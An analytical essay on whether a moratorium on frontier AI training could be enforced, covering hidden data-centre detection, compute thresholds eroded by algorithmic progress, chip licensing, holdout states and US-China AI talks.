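Hidden chips become an unmanageable problem as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten put that point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is actively hiding the site. The number comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts, which is about what 10,000 H100s draw. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

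Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt site gets rid of its heat through rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

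Electricity records are not enough to identify AI data centres. A steady load of 1 megawatt could belong to a hotel or a cold store. Even a 10-megawatt site could be a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified. An owner with a private generator would not appear in the utility's records.

Sales records cover smaller sites, but they show who owns the chips rather than where they are. Epoch AI has traced about 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

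They acknowledge that their estimate could be wrong in either direction. An intelligence agency may be able to find much smaller sites than a researcher with public satellite images can. Someone who conceals a site may also be able to hide a much larger one, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft is more optimistic about domestic searches, in which the police can demand sales records and question technicians, but it also expects difficulty below 100 chips. Satellites stop being reliable at a size more than 600 times the draft's own limit of 16 chips.

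### How long the figure would hold

*Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, infers that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To compare this with a compute threshold, one has to assume how long the chips run. For 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

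A hidden site of that size could therefore complete about 30 runs of 10^24 FLOP in three months. At the threshold in the MIRI draft, satellites alone would be of little use, and enforcement would depend on chip records, informants and police work. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same site would fall well short of completing a single run in 90 days.

This margin shrinks with algorithmic progress, the discovery of training methods that get the same result from less computation. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A single discovery can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

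Suppose a dangerous ability needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, about as much as Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. The time until a hidden site can reach it is:

years = log(FLOP needed today ÷ FLOP the site can perform) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A 90-day run on 10,000 H100s gives about 2.5 years if the yearly gain is threefold and 1.6 years if it is sixfold. The next table also covers longer runs and a larger hidden site.

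| Hidden site | FLOP performed | Time at threefold gain | Time at sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 H100s for one year | 1.2 × 10^26 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10,000 H100s for two years | 2.5 × 10^26 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5 months | 3 months |

The lower rows deserve more attention than the first because a moratorium makes very long runs worthwhile, as Rahman's calculation showed, and a cheat can use a smaller site for longer. More efficient chips also make a project easier to hide, since satellites detect a site's power use and cooling rather than the FLOP it performs.

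If the dangerous ability needed ten times as much computation, each figure in the threefold column would grow by about two years. If the moratorium slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the figure in the first row would rise to almost seven years. Nobody knows what amount of computation to start from, because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a training run of a given size will produce.

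#### A threshold that has to keep falling

Efficiency gains would make a moratorium harder to enforce over rented computing even if no hidden sites exist. If efficiency triples each year, then after five years a developer could match the result of a 10^24 FLOP run with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. One rented H100 can do that much computing in four months for about $8,500 at November's market price, and a provider cannot question every customer who spends that much. The model would be no more capable than one trained at the threshold today, which MIRI considers safe, but the larger runs that MIRI considers dangerous would shrink by the same factor.

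Both treaty designs let officials lower the threshold. In an emergency, the technical body in the MIRI draft could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. These procedures would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would subject more ordinary customers to it.

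The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips and distributed training. It argues that the number of people to watch is manageable because the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, lists 28 ways of checking compliance, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

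The ban on research into better training methods is the least convincing part of the plan. A few people with ordinary computers can do this research, and the draft concedes that small efforts would be hard to detect. In the United States, a ban on publishing the results would also meet the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised against the encryption rules. But even a partial ban could slow progress, since most researchers want to work legally and be recognized for their work. By the arithmetic above, it would help if the amount of computing needed for training fell more slowly.

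### Chips that need a licence to run

Limits built into the chips could reduce the need for resident inspectors. In offline licensing, a regulator issues a licence, a digitally signed file that allows a specific chip to run for a set time or number of operations. The owner loads the file, and the chip's built-in software checks the signature. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one. The chip does not need an internet connection, so the method could also work in a closed facility.

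A licence on each chip would not by itself limit the size of a training run. In the earlier example of a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP, each of the 325 H100s performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, but a chip could perform as many by running a finished model for those 90 days. Designers therefore combine licences with limits on communication, for example by letting a chip exchange data at full speed only with a small, fixed group of others. The group could still run a finished model, but a developer could not efficiently link many groups for a large training run.

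None of this is ready for use against a determined government. In its draft at the end of 2025, MIRI estimated that secure mechanisms were two to five years away. It based this on an earlier estimate by researchers at CNAS and knew of no significant progress since. Weaker versions might be ready in months. Once a mechanism was ready, manufacturers would need up to four years to replace the chips in use, although MIRI hopes that technicians could refit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where they were. Until their chips are replaced or refitted, owners can decline the update.

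Cloud providers can achieve part of this effect sooner. A provider's booking software already controls which machines each customer may start and for how long. A law could forbid providers to release more than a certain number of chip-hours without an approval code from the regulator. Customers have no access to the booking software, so the main risk is a dishonest provider. This approach would work quite well for a company that could lose its licence, but badly for a state-owned cloud.

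### States outside the agreement and Chinese-made chips

A moratorium gives any country that stays out a chance to catch up. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. One counterargument is that outsiders depend on members for hardware, so they could not buy new chips, and the chips they had would wear out or fall behind within a few years.

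That reply is good for small states but weak for China, which has its own chip industry. The United States cannot monitor a factory in Shanghai without the Chinese government's consent. If China joined the agreement, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The design therefore depends much more on Chinese membership than on any rule for cloud providers, because without it no inspector could count or supervise the chips China made.

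For the remaining holdouts, the draft relies on the threat of force. Signatories would promise not to treat a proportionate strike on a data centre as an act of aggression, but that promise would not bind a state that never signed. A strike on a nuclear-armed holdout could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft cites the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent and acknowledges that sanctions failed to stop North Korea. These cases show that governments are sometimes willing to act, but they do not suggest that the threat of force reliably deters holdouts.

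### Intrusion and concentrated power

The MIRI draft accepts that governments could abuse central data centres, the monitoring of training runs and lists of researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence with little public oversight. It also recommends narrow powers, openness and joint control by several countries.

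This answer only partly addresses Schneider-Joseph's fear of permanent authoritarian rule, because it persuades only people who already expect superintelligence to arrive soon. The Executive Council would at first have only two members, each with a veto, and other countries would have no vote on the limits that applied to their own companies. One of the draft's more forceful options, meant to discourage withdrawal, is for the United States and China to install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. A hacker or a future government might misuse such a switch, and a country that relied on AI for its hospitals or power grid would be taking a serious risk.

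A ban that left all other computing alone would be less intrusive than one that shut the chips down, but harder to enforce. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable* points out that some supporters of a pause want people to keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden activity in the same building. The meters and network limits described above are meant to help them do this, and they reveal much less than the training code and data that the MIRI draft requires for runs in its middle band. Raising the lower end of that band would spare many renters the most intrusive checks, but would give the technical body less warning of new training methods.

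### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

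In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about it, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The next round was planned for November and had still not taken place on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

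Neither government appears to have put verifying training limits on the agenda. In the MIRI draft, advance notice of large training runs and a secure channel between officials come at an early stage. Tests of ways to monitor chips come at the next stage, and the ban comes after that.

Unofficial contacts may be further along. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a busy network of private "Track Two" meetings between American and Chinese experts. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, credits years of such meetings with making the nuclear agreement possible. But that agreement was a statement of principle, and neither side has to prove it is complying. A training limit would require each government to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat, told KPBS that the fear of being held back makes AI one of the hardest subjects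 for the two countries to discuss.
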